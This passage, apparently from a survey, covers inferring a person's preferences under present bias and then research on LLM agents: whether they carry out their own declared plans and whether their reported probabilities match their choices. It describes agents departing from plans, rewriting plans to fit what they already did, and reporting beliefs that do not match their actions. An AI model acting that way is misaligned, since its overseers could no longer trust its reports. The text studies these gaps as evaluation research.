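|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Thursday | −1 | −2 | 0 |

She ranks the near gym above the far one on both days, so a friend can safely recommend the near one over the far one. He still can't tell whether she should go at all. This is the main objection to the proposal, because whenever a person's preferences lead her to deviate from her plan, her two rankings disagree about whether what she planned is better than what she did.

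Even the near gym's advantage disappears if we count choices Beth makes in stages. Suppose the far gym takes binding bookings on Monday and the near one doesn't. If Beth knows her own bias, she books the far gym because she would otherwise end up on the sofa. She has then chosen the far gym even though the near one was available.

Bernheim and Rangel work out how little remains when all such sequences count. They consider a sophisticated person choosing between streams of consumption, where $u(c_t)$ is the pleasure from consuming $c_t$ in period $t$, and consuming nothing gives zero. She unambiguously chooses the stream $c$ over $c'$ only if

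$$u(c_1)+\beta\delta u(c_2)+(\beta\delta)^2u(c_3)+\dots\;>\;u(c'_1)+\beta\,[\delta u(c'_2)+\delta^2u(c'_3)+\dots].$$

On the left, $\beta$ applies again in every period because someone could tempt her every day with slightly less pleasure now than she would get by waiting until tomorrow, and she would foresee giving in. With a daily $\beta$ of 0.95 and $\delta=1$, a pleasure thirty days away has to be about 4.7 times as large as one today to be unambiguously better, and a pleasure a year away about 135 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may therefore help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

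They suggest counting only choices that a person settles completely at one moment. For dividing wealth over a lifetime, the best plan is then the one she would choose on the first day, which is close to the long-run view if the first period is short. Only the first day's ranking counts because two plans that differ in what she consumes that day are never both available later. This seems a weak reason to side with the plan. If going to the gym on Thursday came with a biscuit on Monday, Beth could compare that package with the sofa only on Monday, so the method would favor the gym, whereas without the biscuit it would favor neither option.

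A better reason to exclude a choice would be evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when drug-related cues are present. They would therefore judge an addict's welfare by choices made away from those cues. To favor Beth's Monday plan on these grounds, we would need similar evidence that tiredness distorts her view of what exercise will do for her.

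### Revealed and normative preferences

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone does, from normative preferences, which represent that person's actual interests. They would be most suspicious of a choice if the person passively accepted a default, faced a complicated problem, had little experience with it, or was the target of marketing. The same applies to choices between the present and the future, where people may reverse their ranking of the options, as Beth does.

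They list six ways to estimate normative preferences, and consider none of them ideal.

| Method | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | A fitted model of tastes and biases, with a rule for which parameters count | The model may be wrong, and the researcher has to supply the rule |
| Active decisions | What people choose when they have to choose and there is no default | It removes only the influence of the default |
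| Asymptotic choice | What people do after long experience | Nobody can practise saving for retirement many times |
| Aggregated choices | The average choice of many people | It hides differences in taste, and shared errors don't cancel out |
| Self-reports | What people say they want | People may say things to make an impression |
| Informed preferences | What experts advise and educated people choose | Some education is little more than marketing, and short courses rarely change choices |

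How an agent's behavior changes with experience can help reveal its preferences. New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee reduced the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. Cardholders were evidently learning to avoid the fees, rather than happily paying for the convenience of settling their bills late.

Stated plans are on the list as a kind of self-report. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these said they would save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues don't take such statements at face value, but they think it would be strange to infer someone's interests without considering her own views.

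These methods are better at finding mistakes than at choosing between Beth's two rankings. If we made her decide actively, she would choose the gym if we asked her on Monday and the sofa if we asked her on Thursday. Long experience might teach her what exercise is like, but not how much weight the present deserves. In structural estimation, the researcher decides that weight by choosing which parameters count. Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments offer non-binding advice if the different measures tend to agree, and not intervene if they conflict.

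### Modelling the mistake

Goals may be easier to infer if we understand how people go wrong in pursuing them. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) begins with someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. She asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. If we assume that she understands coins, we can't tell from her choices which berries she prefers. But suppose that, after the six heads, she also prefers a 45 per cent chance of a dollar on tails to a 55 per cent chance on heads. If she wants the money, she must think that tails is due. We can then conclude that she prefers blueberries, because each time she asks for them on the outcome she thinks is more likely.

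The researcher first makes a mild assumption about preferences, such as that people want more money, so that a person's bets reveal their beliefs. The researcher then compares these beliefs with the true probabilities, and finally looks for a theory of goals and mistakes that explains the person's behaviour in as many settings as possible.

An observer can learn what a person expects to do by letting her bet on her own later action, with a small payment if she does what she bet on. If she always bets that she will exercise and always watches television instead, she has a false belief about herself. If she would also commit to exercising if asked in advance, Köszegi and Rabin infer that she wants to exercise and overestimates her self-control. The inference is less secure if she sometimes exercises, because she may then bet on exercise to give herself a reason to go. Köszegi and Rabin found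 no way to recover her beliefs in such cases.

The same gap can also support opposite conclusions about what is good for someone. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose to do so if she had to decide in advance, but asks for them during labour. If she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, she had projection bias, and her later choice serves her better. If she knew what the pain would be like but couldn't carry out her plan, Köszegi and Rabin would honour her earlier choice.

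Asking her during labour what she would choose for a future birth could separate these explanations. If she has projection bias, she should want anaesthetics for that birth too, because the pain is vivid. If immediate pain has only overwhelmed her self-control, she should still want to do without them next time.

This method works less well for Beth if she is sophisticated, because she has no false belief to correct. We can call her Thursday choice a mistake only if we assume that the extra weight on the present is an error, and the long-run and revealed-preference views disagree about that. Köszegi and Rabin answer a similar worry by arguing that every inference from choice to welfare needs assumptions that choices can't test. For example, if someone always picks cake over a painful death, her choices can't rule out that she would be happier if death were imposed on her without a choice.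 We reject that possibility because it is absurd, but we can't settle Beth's case the same way, since neither of her rankings is absurd.

The agent may also have no settled preference to recover. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) describes the view that people construct their judgements only when they have to choose or answer a question. Different circumstances draw attention to different aspects of an experience, so the agent might form a new ranking when questioned on Monday and another when choosing on Thursday.

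### Instructions or examples for an AI agent

Someone who delegates decisions to an AI agent must either describe what she wants or show it her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods in an online experiment with American adults. They analysed data from 267 of the 296 people who completed it, excluding six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

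Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Participants then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that these choices would be used to score the agents. A bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, either an agent's or their own, so they had reason to take every stage seriously.

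| What the agent received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 71 and 74 per cent is statistically significant, but it is less than half a question out of 13. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the written instructions. Claude's descriptions did almost as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey these preferences, but participants left out useful information. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546.

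Results differed widely between people. Examples worked better for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, with ties for the rest. Examples had a larger advantage among people whose choices departed more often from expected utility. Such a person might prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, then switch to the larger prize when both chances are a quarter as high. Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56 per cent of participants had picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than half.

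Ellis and Huang scored each agent on how well it predicted the participant's own later choices, so an instruction that expressed what she wished she would choose counted as an error if she chose otherwise. This matters little for lotteries in a session of about half an hour, where present bias can have little effect. It would matter for Beth, because an agent that learned from her past Thursdays would leave her evening free and score well, while one that followed her Monday instructions would book the gym and score badly. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when present bias makes their choices differ from what they say.

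Ellis and Huang gave models both a participant's instructions and their past choices, and looked at the questions on which the two led to different predictions. Claude's predictions matched the instructions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, though they didn't test this. If the same tendency extends to plans, whether an agent follows Beth's Monday ranking or her Thursday one could depend on which model she uses.

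## Comparing an AI agent's declared plan with its execution

An AI agent that books gym classes for Beth may also depart from its own plans. Suppose it writes that it will find a Thursday class, check her calendar and then pay, but it pays without checking. It may have learned something that made the check unnecessary, lost track of that step, or given more weight to finishing quickly than it did when planning. The same explanations could apply to a person, but the agent leaves a much fuller record.

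### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. To build an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser and run it in a loop. At each step, the model generates an action based on the task and everything that has happened so far. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. In a common version of this loop, called ReAct, the model also generates some reasoning before each action.

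Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, define an agent as a rule that turns a history into a next step. The history after $t$ steps is

$$h_t=\langle o_0,x_1,o_1,\dots,x_t,o_t\rangle$$

where $o_0$ is the instruction, each $x_i$ is something the agent did, and each $o_i$ is what it saw in return. If the agent writes a plan first, the plan usually becomes part of the text that the model reads at every later step. Nothing forces the model to follow it.

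Developers can log every word in an agent's input before each action, whereas we can never record everything that Beth saw, felt and remembered between Monday and Thursday. The agent's weights also usually stay the same throughout a task, so the same rule produces both the plan and the actions. Any shift in its preferences must then come from valuing the same outcomes differently in a different context. For example, it might rank checking the calendar above saving a step when someone asks it for a plan, and reverse that ranking when the payment button is on the screen, even though its input contains nothing new about the class or the calendar.

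The description of an agent's situation has to exclude its position in the run, just as the description of a person's has to exclude the date. For example, "The payment page is now open" describes how far the agent has got, and the agent knew when planning that it would get there.

Some systems use one model to plan and another to act, so a gap between plan and action may only reflect a difference between the two models. A single gap may also be due to chance, because models usually generate text partly at random and an agent can act differently in two runs with identical histories. We need repeated runs to find out how often the agent would depart from the same plan.

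### What counts as an agent's plan

Researchers can treat several kinds of text as an agent's stated plan, and each is evidence of something different.

When someone asks a model how to reach a goal, it may list steps that ought to work even if it would rarely carry them all out. Its plan is therefore not necessarily a prediction of its actions. The plan can also change what the agent does, because the model reads it before acting. Similarly, people who make a plan to get a flu shot are more likely to get one.

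A forecast made in a separate conversation avoids this influence. A researcher can describe the task to another copy of the model, ask how likely it would be to check the calendar, and compare the answer with how often the acting copy checks it. The forecast is evidence of what the model can predict about itself, which may differ from what it would do. The researcher could also ask for a forced choice to learn which option the model ranks higher before acting.

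The reasoning that a model writes before an action usually concerns the next step or two, so it is better evidence of what the agent was attending to than of a settled plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also warn that such explanations need not reflect the computation that produced the action. Developers may remove old reasoning from the history to save space, in which case the agent at step ten can still see its plan but not its reasons for choosing it.

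Many agents also receive a plan from their developers. Departing from that plan shows that the agent did not follow an instruction, but not whether its own ranking of the options changed, since it may never have preferred the plan.

### The declaration-execution gap

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested plans that agents wrote for themselves. They used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores in a simulated home described in text. Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing reported bugs in real software.

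Each model worked under three conditions:

- In the first, it acted in a ReAct loop without writing a plan.
- In the second, it chose a type of plan and wrote one, then acted in the same loop with the plan in view.
- In the third, it chose a type of plan, and software then made it work in that way.

There were four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. In a search plan, the agent writes several competing plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the best attempt.

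For the second condition, Oota and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether the agent kept to its plan. The program removes any text that doesn't describe an action, then looks for actions that match the remaining steps in the declared order. The agent may take other actions in between, but the plan counts as preserved only if every step the program can score appears. In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to take a mug from a countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before taking the mug, which the check allows.

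| Plans preserved | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract's range of 22 to 45 per cent leaves out the WebArena results and Gemma's 12.1 per cent on SWE-bench. In most of these settings, the agents failed the check more often than they passed it.

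The models preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved between 37 and 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, between 5 and 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. An all-or-nothing check would produce a decline even if agents didn't lose track of long plans. If each step has the same independent chance $p$ of appearing in order, a plan with $n$ steps is preserved with probability $p^n$.

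On SWE-bench, DeepSeek preserved 25.6 per cent of plans with four or five steps. If those plans averaged 4.5 steps, $p$ is about 0.74, and we would expect DeepSeek to preserve about 14 per cent of plans with 6.5 steps. It preserved 15.5 per cent of plans with six or seven steps. The same calculation is within about 7 percentage points of the actual figure for ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions are Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld. We would expect Gemma to preserve about 36 per cent of its longer plans there, but it preserved only 5 per cent. Plan length may not explain this gap, because Gemma's longer plans were mostly hierarchical and probably written for harder chores.

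### When a failed check is not a mistake

An agent fails the check whether it sensibly changes its plan or makes a mistake. If the agent had found a clean mug and skipped the sink, it would have failed just as if it had forgotten to wash a dirty one. An agent that makes no mistakes can therefore fail often. If new information has an independent 10 per cent chance of making each step of a six-step plan unnecessary, the agent will carry out only $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent, of its plans as declared.

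The more detailed a plan is, the more often we should expect new information to disrupt it. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) uses the term plan drift for the way a plan becomes less useful as the agent acts and its surroundings change. A chess player can keep trying to control the centre through many surprises, but may have to abandon a list of exact moves after one unexpected reply. An agent that writes "take the mug from the countertop" will therefore break its plan more often than one that writes "find a mug", even if both act identically.

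The check is especially unsuited to contingent plans. In one search plan, the agent listed what it would do if a tomato was in the fridge and what it would do if it was on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop. An agent that follows such a plan correctly will complete only one of the two lists. Oota and colleagues caution that this makes their figures for search plans not comparable with the others, though agents rarely chose search in most settings.

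People also find it hard to say whether an agent kept to its plan. Two people judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. It does about as well as a second human judge, but its verdict on a single run is weak evidence that the agent departed from its plan.

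Oota and colleagues also had another language model score how much of its plan each agent completed. If an agent had explicitly revised its plan, the judge model compared its later actions with the revised version. This is fairer to an agent that replans for a good reason, but an agent can also score well by rewriting its plan to fit whatever it has just decided to do. To tell these cases apart, we need timestamped records of the original plan and its revisions.

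### Does keeping to the plan help?

If agents mostly depart from their plans for good reasons, making them follow those plans should worsen their results. Oota and colleagues instead found large improvements when software enforced a structure. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench. This suggests that many departures were execution failures, but these figures exaggerate how much the agents gained from keeping to their plans.

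The 92 per cent comes from running search on every ALFWorld task, whichever type of plan DeepSeek had chosen. Search tried about three plans per task, each in a freshly reset home, and kept the attempt the judge preferred. The extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge reached only 53 per cent. But an agent that tries several plans and keeps the best result has not shown that it can stick to one. When the software used the type of plan DeepSeek had chosen, the success rate was 72 per cent.

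Predefined plans give a cleaner comparison, because the software doesn't let the agent change the remaining steps.

| Benchmark and model | Success with a plan it could ignore | Success with a fixed plan | Success with the best structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 48% | 56% | 92% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 54% | 55% | 80% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 15% | 52% | 60% (hierarchical) |
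| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 36% | 37% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 22% | 30% | 33% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 13% | 25% | 29% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 47% | 37% | 58% (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 34% | 36% | 58% (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 30% | 29% | 38% (hierarchical) |

Gemma improved greatly on ALFWorld when it had to follow a fixed plan, so lapses probably made it fail many tasks. DeepSeek did worse on WebArena with a fixed plan, so the freedom to change course seems to have been useful there. In several other cases, the fixed plan made little difference. Gemma completed only 11 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan, so it may instead have improved because it was bad at working in an open-ended loop.

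Hierarchical plans worked best on SWE-bench, and again this wasn't because agents finished them. Oota and colleagues report how many steps were completed for only one set of runs, in which DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had almost 14 steps on average and the agent completed about two, or 16 per cent. It still fixed more faults with these plans than with any other type. Completing the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent completed its plan.

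These gains also don't show whether a deviation was an execution failure or was driven by preference. A friend who drove Beth to the gym would raise her attendance whether she had forgotten to go or preferred the sofa by Thursday evening. Similarly, software that makes an agent run its tests will help whether the agent had lost track of the tests or had come to care more about finishing.

### Reminding an agent of its plan

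A reminder can help separate these explanations, because it should help someone who forgot the plan more than someone who changed their mind. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) included a reminder in *From Plan to Action*, a study of 21,120 runs by software-repair agents. The standard plan, supplied by the developers, had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues also tried removing, adding and reordering phases, and leaving out the plan.

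They scored compliance with three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. The overall score is

$$PC=(\text{coverage}\times\text{order}\times\text{fidelity})^{1/3}.$$

An agent that reproduces the fault before looking through the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores $(1\times0.75\times1)^{1/3}$, or 0.91. One that finds the code, patches it and stops scores $(0.5\times0.5\times1)^{1/3}$, or 0.63. The score shows how far each agent strayed, whereas an all-or-nothing check would fail both. Scoring also needs much less interpretation, because it only involves sorting actions into a few broad phases. Two people and the program agreed almost perfectly on how to sort 320 actions, with a kappa of 0.99.

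When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models they tested fixed more faults, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. DeepSeek-V3 therefore seems to have sometimes departed from the plan because it had lost track of it. However, a reminder also repeats an instruction, so it might lead an agent to follow a plan it remembered but had given little weight. The reminders may have helped the other models by bringing them back from detours such as exploring unrelated folders.

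Some departures from the plan looked sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault on easier problems, where the description probably contained enough detail to locate it, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Each model also solved some problems only when it had no plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have done so because it had seen the fix during training, so these successes don't prove that skipping the test was good judgement.

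An agent's actions can also match a plan that had no influence on them. Without any plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases in order, and GPT-5 mini went through many of them. Their compliance under the standard plan therefore partly reflects habits from training. For plans that agents write themselves, a researcher could check for this by comparing each plan with a run in which the agent never saw it.

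Chance also affects whether an agent solves a problem. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on 497 problems, and the outcome varied between runs for 19 to 42 per cent of them, depending on the model. A difference between one run with a reminder and one without it would therefore be weak evidence that the reminder had an effect. When they repeated their comparisons on the problems with stable outcomes, they still found that reminders helped.

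### Planning ahead and acting step by step

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used tasks with no surprises, so new information could not explain why an agent departed from its plan. They wrote 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or moving patients between hospital beds, and gave agents a full description of each in plain English. A formal model of each task determined which actions were possible and whether a plan had reached the goal.

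In one condition, a language model had to write a complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted step by step and could check the current state at any time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given enough steps, acting step by step need never produce worse results, because the agent could always write a complete plan first and then carry it out. Yet the best system, GPT-4o, solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks when planning in advance and only 40 per cent when acting step by step. GPT-4o is an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and newer models may do better.

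The same model therefore chose worse actions when it chose them one at a time. Its behavior changed with the context, but its preferences don't appear to have changed. Most failed runs ended because the agent attempted something impossible, such as lifting a block that had another on top of it, and nothing suggests that it wanted to fail. Before we attribute a gap to preferences, we need evidence that the agent understood its options in both contexts.

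The agents also checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and they never checked it in 58 per cent of the runs in which they took any action. This helps in interpreting a gap, because an agent that departs from its plan without checking anything is unlikely to be responding to new information. The agents also missed some information they should have acted on. Persisting with a plan is not useful when the goal is unreachable, but agents recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at the ten impossible tasks.

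### Recording why an agent changes its plan

Some agent designs record what led to each revision. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) split a web agent's work into three layers. The agent first writes subgoals, such as filtering a shop's products by price. It then tries to achieve each one by clicking and typing, and a language model checks whether it has succeeded. If a subgoal keeps failing, the agent decides whether to repair the plan or write a new one.

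Comparing an agent's plan with its execution separates an agent that abandons a step from one that can't carry it out. Aghzal and colleagues found that agents mainly struggled to carry out subgoals, so many of the gaps are execution failures. A single round of replanning substantially improved the results, even though the revised plans matched human-written ones less well. For plans in ordinary English, the share of human steps with a direct match fell from 61 to 56 per cent. An agent can therefore move away from a good plan and do better, perhaps because it has learned how the website works.

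*Ego2World* (2026), which tests agents on simulated cooking tasks, describes an agent with an even more explicit record. The agent keeps a map of what it believes about the kitchen. When something goes wrong, it updates the map and then rewrites the affected part of its plan, using a written description of the cause. For instance, if the agent fails to put a cup into a machine because the door is shut, a belief-driven revision should appear in the log as the failed action, the corrected belief and the new steps, in that order.

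None of these studies sorts departures from a written plan into belief-driven revisions, preference-driven deviations, mispredictions and execution failures. The closest attempt concerns beliefs instead of plans. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) studies games in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. The system estimates how likely each player is to be a werewolf and flags any vote that doesn't follow from this estimate. It then distinguishes three kinds of departure:

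- A harmful departure ignores a useful estimate and hurts the agent's own side.
- A justified one relies on evidence that the estimate left out.
- A strategic one serves some other purpose, as when a werewolf votes against a teammate to avoid suspicion.

The strategic category would also be useful for plans, because an agent that breaks a plan may be pursuing the same goal by another route, just as an agent that votes against its estimate may still want what it wanted before. But the harmful category mixes the cause of a departure with its result. An agent can forget a step and still get a good result by luck, or respond sensibly to new information and get a bad one.

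A researcher who labels departures from plans should therefore record the cause and the outcome separately. For the gym booking, the researcher could check the log for anything the agent saw about Beth's calendar between writing the plan and paying. If the agent saw nothing relevant, it is unlikely to have changed its plan because its beliefs changed. If it saw a message that she was free all Thursday, it may have skipped the check for that reason, but it might have skipped it anyway. To find out, the researcher would have to rerun the agent without the message.

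## Checking whether an AI agent's reports describe its choices

A language model will give a probability when someone asks for one, whether or not anything like that number affects what it does. Suppose the agent that paid for Beth's class without checking her calendar had reported a 2 per cent chance of a clash. This would suggest that it skipped the check because it thought a clash was unlikely, but only if its reports are connected with its actions. If they aren't, they can't help us tell a change in its beliefs from a change in its preferences.

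*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which the model gpt-oss-20b, moving through a small maze drawn in text, took an action that did not match its report. In each case it correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked a certain direction, yet it chose to move that way. Three cases don't show how often this happens. Measuring that requires many cases and a definition of what it means for a report to match an action.

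### A test that assumes no particular utility function

Experimenters can pay people for accurate forecasts, but nobody knows what incentive would work on a language model. We also don't know the model's preferences in advance. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that needs neither an incentive nor known preferences. They check whether the model's choices could have come from a roughly rational agent that believed the probability the model reported.

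The test applies to decisions that depend on a fact the model doesn't know, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Let $w$ be 1 if she has it and 0 if she doesn't, let $p$ be the model's reported probability that $w=1$, and let $a$ be the action it chooses. The researcher, who knows $w$, describes the same patient to the model in two separate conversations, asking for $p$ in one and $a$ in the other.

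The report has to be sufficient, which means that once we know $p$, the action tells us nothing more about $w$:

$$P(w=1\mid p,a)=P(w=1\mid p).$$

Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 20 patients and rules it out in the other 80. If the report is sufficient, 30 per cent of each group should be ill, or 6 of the 20 and 24 of the 80. If instead 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 80 are ill, the model has picked out patients who were more likely to be ill, although it reported the same chance for everyone. Its diagnoses were therefore affected by information that its reported chances don't reflect.

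The report doesn't have to be accurate to be sufficient. If half of each group was ill, making 50 of the 100 patients, the model would be underestimating the risk, but its report would still be sufficient.

An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would satisfy sufficiency, because its actions would carry no information about anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require monotonicity, meaning that choices must shift in one direction as $p$ rises. If the only options are to diagnose the disease or rule it out, the share of diagnoses must not rise over one range of $p$ and fall over another. Monotonicity is harder to define with more options, because a model that can also defer the decision may do so more often as the risk rises from 10 to 40 per cent, and less often as it rises to 80.

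They deal with this by giving each action a weight, $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$, where $u(a,w)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $w$. The weight is how much better the action is if the patient is ill than if she is healthy. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model chooses $a$ when it reports $p$. Monotonicity then means that for any $p<p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\;\le\;\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

The analyst doesn't know the weights, so he looks for any set, not all equal, that satisfies the inequality. In this example, weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 satisfy it.

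| Reported chance of disease | Rules it out (weight 0) | Defers (weight 0.5) | Diagnoses it (weight 1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.80 |

Now suppose the model cannot defer and diagnoses the disease in 10, 60 and 20 per cent of patients at the three levels. No weights will work, because the sum either rises and then falls or falls and then rises.

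Since the analyst may choose any weights, a model would pass even if it diagnosed the disease less often as its reported probability rose. An agent that wanted to be wrong would act that way. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image planner caused the same problem for the smoker, and here too we can rule out such an agent only by assumption.

### Why the two conditions are enough

Yamin and colleagues define a near-rational agent as one that chooses the probabilities of its actions, $q$, to maximise

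$$\sum_a q_a\,\big[\,p\,u(a,1)+(1-p)\,u(a,0)\,\big]-C(q).$$

The first part is expected utility. The second, $C$, is a convex function that lets the agent sometimes take an action that isn't the best. Depending on its shape, $C$ can describe an agent that makes random errors or one that is reluctant to depart from a default policy. The rule Evans and colleagues used for their hungry walker, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, is a special case.

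If an agent like this reports truthfully, its report must be sufficient. The patient's description enters the formula only through $p$, so the agent treats all patients with the same $p$ alike. Any remaining variation in its actions is random and can't help us guess who is ill.

Its choices also have to be monotone. Suppose it chooses $q$ at $p$ and $q'$ at a higher probability $p'$. By the agent's own standard, $q$ is at least as good as $q'$ at $p$, and $q'$ is at least as good as $q$ at $p'$. Adding these two inequalities cancels $C$ and leaves

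$$(p'-p)\Big(\sum_a q'_a\,d_a-\sum_a q_a\,d_a\Big)\ge 0.$$

Since $p'$ is larger than $p$, the weighted sum cannot fall. If $C$ is strictly convex, two different mixtures of actions never tie for best, so the sum rises whenever the choices change.

For the converse, suppose a model's record satisfies both conditions. By a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, if the weighted sum never falls, some convex $C$ makes the observed choices optimal. We can then construct an agent that believes $p$ and takes each action as often as the model did. Because the report is sufficient, this agent also treats ill and healthy patients exactly as the model did at each $p$. Nobody could distinguish the model from this agent using only their reports, their actions and the patients' true conditions. A stricter test would need other data or an assumption about the model's preferences.

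### Four models and four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tried the test on structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the others used probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-4 Scout. For each task they drew 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. Each language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

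A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 pairings of model and task. To measure how much the reports left out, the researchers trained a program to predict who was ill from $p$ alone, then from $p$ and the action, and compared the average squared errors. In the example of the 100 patients, knowing the action would cut the error by 11 per cent, from 0.21 to 0.1875.

| Model | Average cut in error from knowing the action | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
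|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The failures were therefore small in practice for every model except Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairings, and knowing the action made the predictions slightly worse for DeepSeek on crying infants. Heart disease was the hardest task, with an average cut of 16 per cent.

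Choices were strictly monotone in nine pairings. Six more pairings were inconclusive because the confidence interval for the smallest rise in the weighted sum reached zero. Llama violated monotonicity slightly on fever, where the sum fell by about 0.01 at one step even with the best weights. The pairing of Llama with crying infants showed the clearest rise but also the strongest evidence against sufficiency, so a model's choices can follow its reported probability closely even when the report leaves out much of what guides them.

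The researchers also checked whether the reports satisfied the law of iterated expectations. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and a 50 per cent chance of an abnormal heart tracing. It also puts the chance of disease at 60 per cent if the tracing is abnormal and 20 per cent if it is normal. These last three estimates imply an overall chance of disease of 40 per cent, not 30. The models' reports were typically much more inconsistent in this way than those of a program trained on the true probabilities, and doing well on the decision tests didn't guarantee doing well on this one. If an agent's forecasts after some piece of news don't average to its earlier forecast, we can't assume that it mishandled the news, because its forecasts may have been inconsistent before the news arrived.

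### What a failure or a pass leaves open

An agent can fail the sufficiency test without misreporting. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question about the same patient, the reported probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. If each report is a noisy reading of a steadier belief, an action based on that belief will carry information that the report lacks, as it will if the agent rounds its reports.

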